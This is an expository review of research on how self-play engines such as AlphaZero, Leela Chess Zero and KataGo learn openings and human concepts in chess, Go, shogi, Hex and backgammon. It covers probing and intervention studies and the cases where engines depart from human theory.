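AlphaZero won every match, but the results reflect its strength more than the merits of the openings. In the French, it won 39 of its 50 games with White because Stockfish handled Black's position badly. AlphaZero did not lose a single game when it defended the French itself, which suggests that the opening is not close to losing for Black.

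The column for Black is more useful because it shows how a very strong program fared when it had to defend. AlphaZero lost 19 of its 600 games with Black and drew 533. Stockfish could not regularly win against any of the twelve openings, at least at one minute per move. AlphaZero lost more games than it won with Black in only three openings. Its worst result was three wins and seven losses in the Sicilian with 2...e6, a difference that can easily be luck over 50 games. All twelve openings were sound enough for AlphaZero to hold in these games, including the French and the Caro-Kann, which it had largely given up in training. The results don't show whether any of the openings holds against perfect play.

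The openings on the list were also chosen for their popularity among people, so the list could show that AlphaZero uses human openings but not how much AlphaZero plays that people don't. The judgement of strong players helps a little here. In *Game Changer*, the English grandmaster Sadler and the women's international master Regan, who studied thousands of AlphaZero's games, write that much of its play matches what people have come to accept over the past 200 years, though this is their impression of whole games rather than a count.

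### One shogi opening out of two

Silver and colleagues found in the journal article that in shogi, AlphaZero often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely played the other, departing from it on the first move. One opening therefore meets the standard of frequency, while the other meets little more than the standard of occurrence. AlphaZero's choice of a different first move does not show that the rarely played opening loses.

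People who looked at the games noticed the differences more than the similarity. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* quotes an unnamed shogi enthusiast who thought AlphaZero had abandoned all known openings and the usual principles of king safety. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) quotes Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major titles, as saying that some moves, such as bringing the king to the centre, go against shogi theory.

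These reactions are consistent with the frequency count, because a shogi opening includes both the first few moves and the way a player then arranges the pieces and shelters the king. AlphaZero could play familiar first moves and then arrange its pieces in an unfamiliar way. The enthusiast's "all" is too strong, given how often AlphaZero played one of the two main openings in training. But with only two openings on the list, compared with twelve in chess, shogi offers much weaker evidence that self-play rediscovers human theory.

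### When standard openings appear

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) followed the openings through training more closely in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. The team, which included Kramnik, trained AlphaZero for a million steps, each adjusting the weights using 4,096 positions, and saved the network at regular intervals. They could then see the probability each saved network's policy assigned to every opening move before any search.

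For about the first 25,000 steps, the policy rated the opening moves about equally. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, it adopted standard openings. The probabilities of 1.d4 and 1.e4 both rose quickly, and 1.e4 became an established choice within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training time. Black has 20 legal replies to 1.e4, and human players mostly choose among four of them: 1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6. The untrained network gave these four a combined probability of 20%, as expected if all 20 replies are equally likely, and this later rose to 80%.

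The 80% figure may understate the program's preference for the four standard replies, because noise was added to each search in training. If a policy considered only those four replies and were blended with 25% evenly spread noise, they would have 0.75 + 0.25 × 4/20 = 0.80 of the probability. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because in training the noise enters before the search, which can overrule it. But noise could still account for all of the 20% that went to the other sixteen moves.

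The Centre Game, an old human opening that begins 1.e4 e5 2.d4, was briefly a favourite in AlphaZero's training but did not survive to the end. At first, 2.d4 and 2.Nf3 both gained probability. Then the probability of 2.d4 fell almost as fast as it had risen, and 2.Nf3 became the standard move. Human players have also moved away from the Centre Game, which is now rare among grandmasters.

McGrath and colleagues found that the network mostly learned the value of the pieces between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, just before it learned the openings. The openings came later because, until a program can keep its pieces and exploit an extra one, later blunders decide the game and the first move has almost no effect on who wins. Once play is less random, a good first move improves the results enough for the search to find it.

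The point in training when opening knowledge appears depends on the settings. Every 1,000 steps, McGrath and colleagues updated the network that generated the games, and they note that a faster or slower schedule would shift that point. They ruled out the possibility that opening knowledge appeared only because the initial stock of random games had run out, since training used up that stock within 250 steps. They studied only the settings that had produced the strongest program, so they don't know whether a weaker version would learn in the same order.

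AlphaZero found standard openings well before it overtook Stockfish, which took 300,000 steps, or four hours, in DeepMind's original run. At that pace, the 25,000 to 60,000 steps in which those openings emerged would take 20 to 48 minutes. The network refined its openings over the hundreds of thousands of steps that followed. A program evidently does not have to be superhuman to find that 1.e4 and 1.d4 are good moves, and in this respect the rediscovery is less remarkable than it may sound.

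### First moves in human history and in training

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's development with five centuries of human games. They measured how widely White's first moves were spread, using entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of first move i. If everyone plays the same move, H is 0 bits. If all 20 moves are equally common, it is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power H converts the entropy into a number of equally common moves, which is easier to picture.

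| First moves | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally common moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

Human players opened almost exclusively with 1.e4 at first and only gradually took up 1.d4, 1.c4 and 1.Nf3. AlphaZero started with every first move and narrowed its choice. Andrei Kapishnikov, one of the paper's lead researchers, described this reversal in ChessBase's *Winning starts with what you know*.

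The contrast is real, but the different starting points explain much of it. The untrained network's entropy could only fall because it started at the maximum, while human entropy started close to zero and had little room to fall. The early human figure also comes from just 135 games, all that the database contains from those four centuries. Those players read the same few books and copied each other, which the untrained network could not do.

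The final gap between 1.87 bits and almost 3 is also weak evidence of a real difference. For White's first move, the imaginary policy from the previous calculation has four equally good choices and thus 2 bits of entropy. A quarter of evenly spread noise raises this to 3.12 bits without changing the policy's preferences. The partly random choice of early moves in training widens the spread as well. AlphaZero's range of seriously considered first moves may therefore be much closer to that of modern grandmasters than the table suggests.

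Some AlphaZero training runs settled on the Berlin Defence (3...Nf6) as the main reply to the Ruy Lopez, while others chose the more traditional 3...a6. The runs that favoured the Berlin did so soon after learning the basics of the game. Human players did not accept it as the equal of 3...a6 until Kramnik's match with Kasparov, and they also had to work out how Black should play the resulting endgame. The opening's bad reputation did not affect AlphaZero, because the untrained network gave 3...Nf6 about the same chance as any other legal reply.

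## Human concepts inside the networks

Chess players open with 1.e4 to control the centre and free a bishop, and they castle early to keep the king safe. A network that prefers the same moves may not contain these ideas, because it could calculate its move probabilities in a different way. Several research groups have therefore looked for human concepts inside the networks.

A concept here is a function that assigns a number or a yes/no answer to a position. One example returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Another is mobility, a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's.

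The claim that AlphaZero "has" the concept of mobility may mean only that an observer could work out mobility from the network's internal numbers. This is trivial for some concepts. For example, an observer could count the bishops from the input alone, because it lists the location of every piece. The claim may also mean that the network computes mobility, so that its layers make mobility easier to read than it was in the input. Or it may mean that the network uses mobility, in which case changing its internal representation of mobility would change the move or the evaluation. A network could compute a concept and then ignore it, so evidence that it computes the concept doesn't establish that it uses it.

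### How the probes work

McGrath and colleagues, who dated AlphaZero's openings, also searched its network for concepts. After each of its 20 blocks, the network represents the position as 16,384 numbers, called activations, with 256 for each square of the board. Most of the broad concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older version of the Stockfish engine that evaluated positions by adding handwritten scores for factors such as material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety and threats. The team wrote another 116 functions for more specific features, such as pins and forks.

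For every concept, block and saved network, they then trained a probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the activations. If the concept is a number, the probe is a weighted sum:

g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (g(z_n) − c_n)² + λ Σ |w_i|

where c_n is the true value of the concept in position n. The first term is the average squared error over N positions. The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the network. For yes/no concepts, the probe converts the weighted sum into a probability.

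The probes are deliberately simple, because a more powerful model could compute king safety from the locations of the pieces, and its success would reveal nothing about AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues trained the numerical probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on another 30,000. They used the same positions for every saved network, so any change in a probe's accuracy had to come from the network.

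They scored the numerical probes with r²:

r² = 1 − Σ (c_n − g(z_n))² / Σ (c_n − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. Suppose three positions have true scores of −2, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average to 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A probe with this score can rank the positions correctly and still underestimate every advantage by half.

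Three controls test whether a high probe score reflects something the network has learned. Probes trained on the raw input measure how well the concept can be predicted without the network. Probes trained on a network with random weights measure how much of the score comes merely from expanding the position into thousands of numbers. The third control replaces the concept with random numbers, which a probe should not be able to predict, and its score was zero in every case.

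A network can rearrange the information in the input so that a weighted sum is enough to extract a concept, but it can't add information about the position. A higher r² in later blocks than at the input measures this rearrangement. The probes therefore test whether the network computes a concept, but not whether it uses it.

### What AlphaZero's network computes

Stockfish 8's total score, which combines all its handwritten terms, could be read from the network after ten blocks with an r² above 0.75 from 64,000 training steps onwards. Accuracy was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. Many other concepts became readable from around 32,000 steps, while the program was adopting standard openings. A second training run from different random weights gave similar results.

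In a trained network, the accuracy with which concepts could be read typically rose over the first ten blocks and then stayed level. One exception was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, for which accuracy kept rising throughout the network. Detecting this threat requires considering the opponent's possible moves, so the network must look ahead a little without the tree search.

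Other concepts became harder to read in the later blocks. Predictions of Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance were most accurate in the early blocks, and their accuracy then dropped sharply. The network may use these concepts in an intermediate calculation and then discard them, or the later blocks may encode them in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

The probes found little trace of a few concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, which players count because such pawns block the bishop. Pawn concepts were overrepresented among these failures, and McGrath and colleagues suspect the probes are the cause. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so information about them may be spread over many activations, and the penalty on weights tends to limit how many activations a probe uses. A low score is therefore weak evidence that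 AlphaZero lacks a concept.

McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions (about 15) where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In twelve of them, the prediction was better for White than Stockfish's score, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. Many of the positions came from the middle of a queen exchange.

A difference in how the two engines search explains the pattern. Stockfish searches further when an exchange is under way, so it never applies its evaluation formula to a position where a queen is about to be captured. AlphaZero's simulations can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. The probe's "errors" in these positions reflect those pending captures, which Stockfish's formula leaves out. This was the first combination of concept, block and training step that the team tried, so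 they had not searched for a striking example. The r² score measures agreement with Stockfish 8's formula, which is only one attempt to put chess knowledge into numbers.

### The order in which concepts appeared

To see which concepts mattered for AlphaZero's evaluations, McGrath and colleagues turned the method around and tried to predict the network's value output v from the concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

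The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the range of v. When the only inputs are the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the fitted weights are in effect AlphaZero's piece values. After 128,000 steps, they came close to the conventional values that beginners usually learn, which are three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

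Among the broader concepts used as inputs, material was the first to predict v, starting at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000 steps and later. Space, a measure of how much territory a side controls, began to contribute late and had little weight.

Before seeing these measurements, the former world champion Kramnik studied samples of 100 games between successive versions of AlphaZero and reached a similar conclusion.

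| Training steps | Measurements | Kramnik's assessment of the version |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material begins to predict the value | Crude idea of material, loses pieces in complicated exchanges |
| 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to count | Solid on material, overestimates its own attacks |
| 64,000 | Stockfish's total score readable at r² above 0.75 | Better at attacking the king and sacrificing material |
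| 128,000 | Piece values near the conventional ones | Much better at judging which attacks will succeed |

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To check this, the team had the versions play 1,000 games from ten tactical openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 steps added 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones, and the next doubling added 152 and 123. These differences fit Kramnik's view, but they are small and come from only ten openings of each kind.

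Human beginners, like AlphaZero, learn about material before king safety. This probably has more to do with the game itself than with any similarity between human minds and AlphaZero. King safety, like a good first move, hardly affects the result until players stop losing pieces by mistake. People also learn in this order because most teachers explain the piece values in the first lesson, whereas AlphaZero had no teacher.

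### What else a probe might detect

A probe may detect something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. A player with an extra rook usually has more moves available, so a network that represented only material would also carry some information about mobility. If material and mobility had a correlation of 0.6, a probe for mobility could reach an r² of 0.36 (0.6²) from material alone. Testing on new positions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two are correlated there as well. An r² of 0.75 would require a correlation of about 0.87 between the substitute and the concept, so high scores make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out. McGrath and colleagues state that their method shows correlation, not causation.

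The natural remedy is to change one concept and hold the rest constant, but this is difficult in chess. If a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen to safety may also put the king in check. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem but can create a state that no real position produces.

Another test is whether a probe still works in unfamiliar positions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back rank start in a random order. This makes memorised openings useless, but ideas such as controlling the centre still apply. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The researchers trained probes on standard chess positions and tested them on both standard and Chess960 positions. The table gives the results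 for the most accurate type of probe.

| Concept | Accuracy in standard chess | Accuracy in Chess960 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
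| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Across all three types of probe, accuracy drops by about 1 to 12 percentage points, less than the 10–20% given in the paper's summary, and the probes keep most of their accuracy. A probe fitted to standard positions may also fail on Chess960 positions even if the network represents the concept in both. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions did no better overall, but they had just 240 training examples.

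More importantly, the network did not learn through self-play. Ruoss and colleagues trained the 270-million-parameter transformer to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations of positions from standard chess, and it plays much more weakly in Chess960 (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). The result is a reason to repeat the test with AlphaZero or Leela Chess Zero, whose concepts may or may not be as fragile.

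### The problem of the human list

Every probe in these experiments tests for a concept that a person chose beforehand. Even accurate probes can't show what share of a network's knowledge is human, because they don't test for ideas that humans haven't named. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* raises the same objection and looks for concepts that people did not have.

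McGrath and colleagues also began to search for concepts without a predefined list. They used a standard technique to break each block's activations down into 36 recurring patterns, or 720 in all, and then looked at where on the board each pattern was active. Some were easy to recognise. One marked the squares that pieces could reach diagonally, and another counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most of the patterns in the later blocks remain unexplained. They may correspond to ideas that nobody has thought of, or the technique may have split familiar ideas into parts that are hard to recognise.

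Monroe and colleagues also looked for features without choosing them in advance. They studied Maia-3, a network that learned from human games to predict human players' moves, and trained an auxiliary model to break its internal calculations down into 8,192 features, each active in few positions. For a sample of these features, they inspected the positions and squares that activated them most strongly. Many of the features matched familiar tactics such as forks and pins, as would be expected of a network trained on human games. In the version of their network for Leela Chess Zero, the team studied how the network uses information from some squares when processing others. One component followed the movements of many pieces early in the game and mostly those of the king late in the game. They describe the work on interpretation as preliminary.

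In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) took Go concepts from comments that volunteer reviewers had written on about 10,000 games. They trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would contain a given Go term. They compared ELF OpenGo, which learned by self-play, with a network that had learned to imitate 228,000 games. The probes were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

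| Term | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki (the opening) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Cut (a move that separates two groups) | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Across all the words tested, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, so a word that was easy to predict from the imitator was nearly always easy to predict from the self-play network. The self-play network did slightly better on most words. Learning from human games therefore gave the imitator no visible advantage in representing what people talk about.

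The 0.97 match is less impressive than it looks, because some words are easier to predict than others. "Up" and "force" have everyday meanings, and both networks scored below 0.6 on them. Joseki and fuseki belong to the opening, so a probe could do well by detecting that the board is nearly empty. Reviewers also don't mention obvious features of a position. When Tomlin and colleagues used exact rules to detect walls, cuts, eyes and ladders on the board, the average scores rose from about 0.7 to 0.96 for the imitator and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo. These results support the claim that human Go concepts can be read from a self-play network, but they are correlations and don't show that the network uses those concepts.

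### Testing the use of concepts in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of play to study an AlphaZero-type program in Hex. In this game, two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A basic concept in Hex is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them that touch both. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player fills the other, so the opponent can't separate the pieces.

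For each of nine such concepts, the researchers built 2,500 boards containing the pattern and trained probes to tell them from similar boards without it. As a control, they moved every cell to a fixed random location. The scrambled boards contain the same information, but the patterns have lost their meaning, so only the difference between the two accuracies is evidence that the network represents the concept.

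The tests of play used 100 positions per concept, in which the program would win if it responded as the concept requires and lose if it didn't. In a test of the bridge, for example, the opponent fills one of the two cells and the program has to fill the other. By the end of training, the program could use all the connecting patterns to win.

It began to pass these tests with search before the policy passed them on its own and before the probe results first clearly improved. This suggests that the search found the right replies by calculation and the network then learned the patterns by training on the search's results. Passing a test with search is limited evidence that the network has learned a concept, because a search can find a forced win without recognising any pattern. The policy's later success without search is stronger evidence.

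The program did less well with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. At the end of training, it still played in them in a quarter of the tests. Human players learn to avoid dead cells because the move is wasted. But if a player has a forced win that survives a wasted move, the result is the same, so training on game results doesn't discourage the move. A network can therefore learn only part of a concept that people find useful if the concept seldom decides a game.

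The network also had to learn the shape of the board because, unlike AlphaGo Zero, it received the cells as a plain list, with no indication of which were neighbours. About three quarters of the way through training, its first layer represented neighbouring cells so similarly that the researchers could reconstruct nearly the whole layout from it.

Lovering and colleagues did not alter the network's representations, so they could not show that a failure to recognise a pattern causes a bad move. In every test for connecting patterns, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so a program that had learned only to interrupt such chains might pass many of these tests.

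### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

To show directly that a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the network's internal numbers and see whether its move changes. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with a transformer from Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They switched off the tree search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. They tested whether the network, given only the starting position, works out the rook move before it chooses the knight move.

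The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not. For each, they made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected the stronger network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker one's. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into the network's calculation for the original position. If the probability of the right move fell, the network had relied on the information stored on that square.

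The square of the player's next move, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in a middle layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an average of 1.88, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares other than that of the first move and the one where the board had been altered, the next most influential lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

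Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first move. Its 4,096 numbers determine how much each square draws on every other. Setting one of them to zero (the link from h4 to g6 in the example) reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

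Unlike the concept probes, these experiments show that the network uses the information they identify, but that information is a future move rather than an idea such as king safety. The test positions were difficult puzzles that the network had solved, many of them with sacrifices, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Like some other Leela networks, this one learned from an earlier network's games rather than its own.

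Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the look-ahead extends further in some positions, with signs of the player's third and fourth moves (the fifth and seventh, counting both sides' moves). The fourth was close to the limit, since probes could identify its square only a little better than chance. The effects varied greatly with the type of position. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares of one often made the network switch to the other, so it considers more than one sequence.

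Finding information in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Probes could find the opponent's replies, for example, but if a reply went to a different square from the player's own moves, replacing the activations at the reply's square had little effect on the choice of move. Cruz suggests that the network may use the information indirectly, in a way this kind of experiment misses.

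### Correct moves that the last layers reject

Sandmann and colleagues found that the same Leela network often finds the right move in an intermediate layer but outputs a different one. They passed each layer's activations directly to the part of the network that produces the policy, to see which move it would output if the calculation stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the solution first but the final output did not. In about half of these "forgotten" puzzles, the correct line ended in checkmate.

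The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers repeated the earlier experiments on them, the square of the player's next move was again unusually important, and probes identified that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's value output also rated the correct move above the chosen one. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

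To find out why, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8's formulas for king safety and threats, as McGrath and colleagues had done. They calculated how each layer's preferred moves would change these scores. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

They then altered the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Changes in random directions had much less effect. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a network uses a human positional concept, because an intervention based on the concept changed the moves as expected. The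 match between the human concept and what the network computes is still loose, since interventions based on some other concepts also helped, though less, and the network's own measure of danger may differ from Stockfish's.

Most sacrifices are bad, so a network that learns from ordinary games will tend to favour safe moves. Puzzles are unusual because people select them for their surprising solutions. Sandmann and colleagues also ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles. The search put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move, so the network would have learned to play the sacrifice if these positions had come up in training.

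## Where engines depart from human theory, and who is right

An engine may compute many of the same concepts as people and still evaluate a particular move differently. It departs from human theory when its search favors a move that players consider bad, or gives one side a clear advantage in a position that they consider even. A surprising move is not necessarily a departure, because a move can be rare without being better than the usual ones. In the second game against Lee Sedol, for example, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its 37th move, as Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) recall in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

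Departures differ in how the engine's move and the human move compare under perfect play.

| Kind of departure | Game-theoretic values | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted human line | The human move is worse | Strong players lose with it, and separately trained engines still reject it after long searches |
| Equally good alternative | The two moves are equal | Both hold up in matches, and different training runs choose differently |
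| Difference in style | The two moves are equal, but people and engines have different aims | The same preference recurs in many positions |
| Engine error | The engine's move is worse, or its evaluation is wrong | The engine changes its evaluation after a longer search or more training on the position |

Match results are the most direct evidence of whether the engine or human theory is right, but small differences take many games to detect. If a joseki lowers a player's chance of winning from 50% to 47%, evenly matched players would need about 2,200 games with the joseki and as many with the alternative to detect the drop from results alone. A deeper search takes much less work, but it relies on the same network and can repeat the same mistake. Experts who agree with the engine after studying its move may have checked the move themselves or may simply be deferring to a stronger player.

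Adoption by professionals has a similar weakness. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives an example from before the engines. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised White's eighth move in a fashionable opening. The move had a respectable win rate, but it soon vanished from professional play.

### Opening rolls in backgammon

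The best-known early departure came from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. Its network estimated the game's result from the current position. During self-play, training moved each estimate towards the estimate for the next position and, at the end of the game, towards the actual result. The strongest versions also used handcrafted features.

In backgammon, players roll two dice to race their pieces, called checkers, around 24 numbered points. With an opening roll of 4-1, experts traditionally moved one checker from point 13 to point 9 and another from point 6 to point 5. If a second checker joins the one on point 5 on the next turn, the pair forms a valuable block. But while that checker is alone, 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit it, and a checker that is hit goes back to the start and loses 20 steps. TD-Gammon also moved a checker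 from point 13 to point 9, but it used the 1 to advance one of its two rearmost checkers from point 24 to point 23.

In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro reported that most experts had switched to the program's move. Players could test it with rollouts, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with random dice and averages the results. The same program plays both sides after either opening move, so many of its errors cancel out. Rollouts by later programs have confirmed that TD-Gammon's move is better for an opening roll of 4-1. For a 2-1, where experts faced a similar choice, the rollouts show almost no difference between the old and new moves.

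The 4-1 is thus a human mistake, while the choices for the 2-1 are nearly equal. Such small differences are meaningful in backgammon because a position's value is an average over future dice rolls. One move can therefore be slightly better than another even with perfect play, whereas in chess a move from a drawn position either keeps the draw or loses it.

### The early 3-3 invasion

The 3-3 invasion is usually played against a stone on the 4-4 point, the fourth line from both edges. Professionals had known the move for generations but considered it a mistake early in the game, because the invader gains only a small corner territory while the opponent gets a wall, which should be most useful when the rest of the board is still empty.

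AlphaGo Master invaded early in several of the online games it played against leading professionals around the start of 2017. It won all 60 games, according to Silver and colleagues. These wins are weak evidence that the invasion is good, since Master was probably strong enough to beat the same opponents without it. AlphaGo Zero's use of the invasion is more informative because, unlike Master's, it came from self-play alone.

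Professionals soon adopted the early invasion, partly because of a change in the moves that follow it. In the usual human sequence, the invader went on to push along the second line and connect, which gained a little territory but also repaired weaknesses in the opponent's wall. Players who followed AlphaGo's example left out this exchange. The traditional objection was that the invasion left the opponent with too strong a wall, but that strength came partly from the exchange.

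Human players were wrong about when to invade and how to continue afterward. The 4-4 stone remains one of the most common first moves among professionals, so the invasion did not refute it. AlphaGo Zero later played its own variation more often, but this is weaker evidence of a human mistake, because the two variations could be equally good and AlphaGo Zero's could have happened to win slightly more of the program's games.

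### The Berlin Defence

AlphaZero also went against an older human judgement when it quickly came to favour the Berlin Defence, but people had already revised that judgement. The critical line continues 4.O-O Nxe4 5.d4 Nd6 6.Bxc6 dxc6 7.dxe5 Nf5 8.Qxd8+ Kxd8 (O-O is castling and + is check). After eight moves the queens are off the board, Black can no longer castle, and two of Black's pawns stand one behind the other. By the usual principles, White should be a little better.

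Black's compensation is the bishop pair and a position with few weaknesses. In the 2000 match Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, reached this endgame four times with White and didn't win once. The results suggested that Black could hold the position, and years of analysis by other grandmasters supported this.

People had misjudged the Berlin (3...Nf6), but the traditional 3...a6 that they preferred was sound too. The training runs that McGrath and colleagues compared are separate evidence, because AlphaZero trained without Kramnik's games. Some runs favored 3...Nf6 and others 3...a6, which would be unlikely if one of the moves were clearly worse. AlphaZero also never lost to Stockfish when it defended the 3...a6 line.

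The choice between the two moves can also reflect a player's aims. Black scores slightly below average in most openings, so training on average results favours a line that produces many draws. A grandmaster who needs to win with Black has good reason to avoid that line, even if both moves lead to a draw with perfect play.

### The flying dagger

The engine KataGo erred in a joseki that arose from the early 3-3 invasion. Players call this joseki the flying dagger and associate it with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. *Flying dagger tesujis*, a post on the Online Go forum, suggests that it may be even more complicated than the taisha and the avalanche, two joseki notorious for their many branches. The post uses an engine trained on the joseki to explore some of its surprising tesujis (clever tactical moves). Some of the lines were very difficult for engines without that training, or were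 blind spots.

A strong engine can miss a move because its policy gives the move a very low probability. Suppose c_puct is 1, the favoured moves have an average value of 0.1, and the policy gives the right move a probability of 0.0001. The search needs about a million simulations before it tries the right move. If a refutation depends on several such moves in a row, even a very long search may not find it.

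Self-play doesn't necessarily correct the mistake, because an engine that underrates a line will seldom play it, and when it does, its opponent makes the same errors. KataGo's developers added positions from outside self-play to its training, and they released intermediate networks so that users could see how each addition changed the evaluation of particular positions.

The new evaluations still came from self-play, so they don't fully establish that people were right about the joseki and KataGo was wrong. The developers warned that the new networks might still be imperfect, and the forum post's analysis comes with no guarantee that it is correct. A reply to the post cites the first game of the 68th Oza, a Japanese title match, between Kyo Kagen and Shibano Toramaru. It describes some branches as possibly not optimal but still manageable for humans, which is a practical reason to choose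 them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

These disagreements concern individual openings. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for more general ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, reports each player's results.

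Like the probes for human concepts, the method represents a concept as a list of weights v on the network's activations. No person labels the positions, however. The labels come from the search, which finds a best line of play and several inferior ones. If z⁺_t stands for the activations after t moves of the best line and z⁻_t for those after t moves of an inferior line, the method chooses v to

minimise Σ |v_i| subject to v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t for every t ≤ T

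where T is the length of the line. The concept must be at least as present in the chosen line as in the rejected one, and the sum limits the weights, as in the probes. (An all-zero v would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the difference has to exceed some margin.) Suppose that at every step the best line has 2 more than the inferior line on one activation and 1 more on another. With a margin of 1, the cheapest solution puts a weight of 0.5 on the first activation and none on the second.

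Schut and colleagues added inferior lines that branched off at different depths, which left fewer accidental solutions. They reversed the inequality for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They skipped pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

To find advanced ideas, researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They searched for concepts in two layers where AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than grandmasters' games did. In one layer, the activations from 17,184 positions spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The raw positions spanned nearly the same number of dimensions in both sets (728 and 730), so the extra variety came from how the network processed them.

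Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, and two filters removed them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept, the researchers looked for a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on others. It had to improve more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

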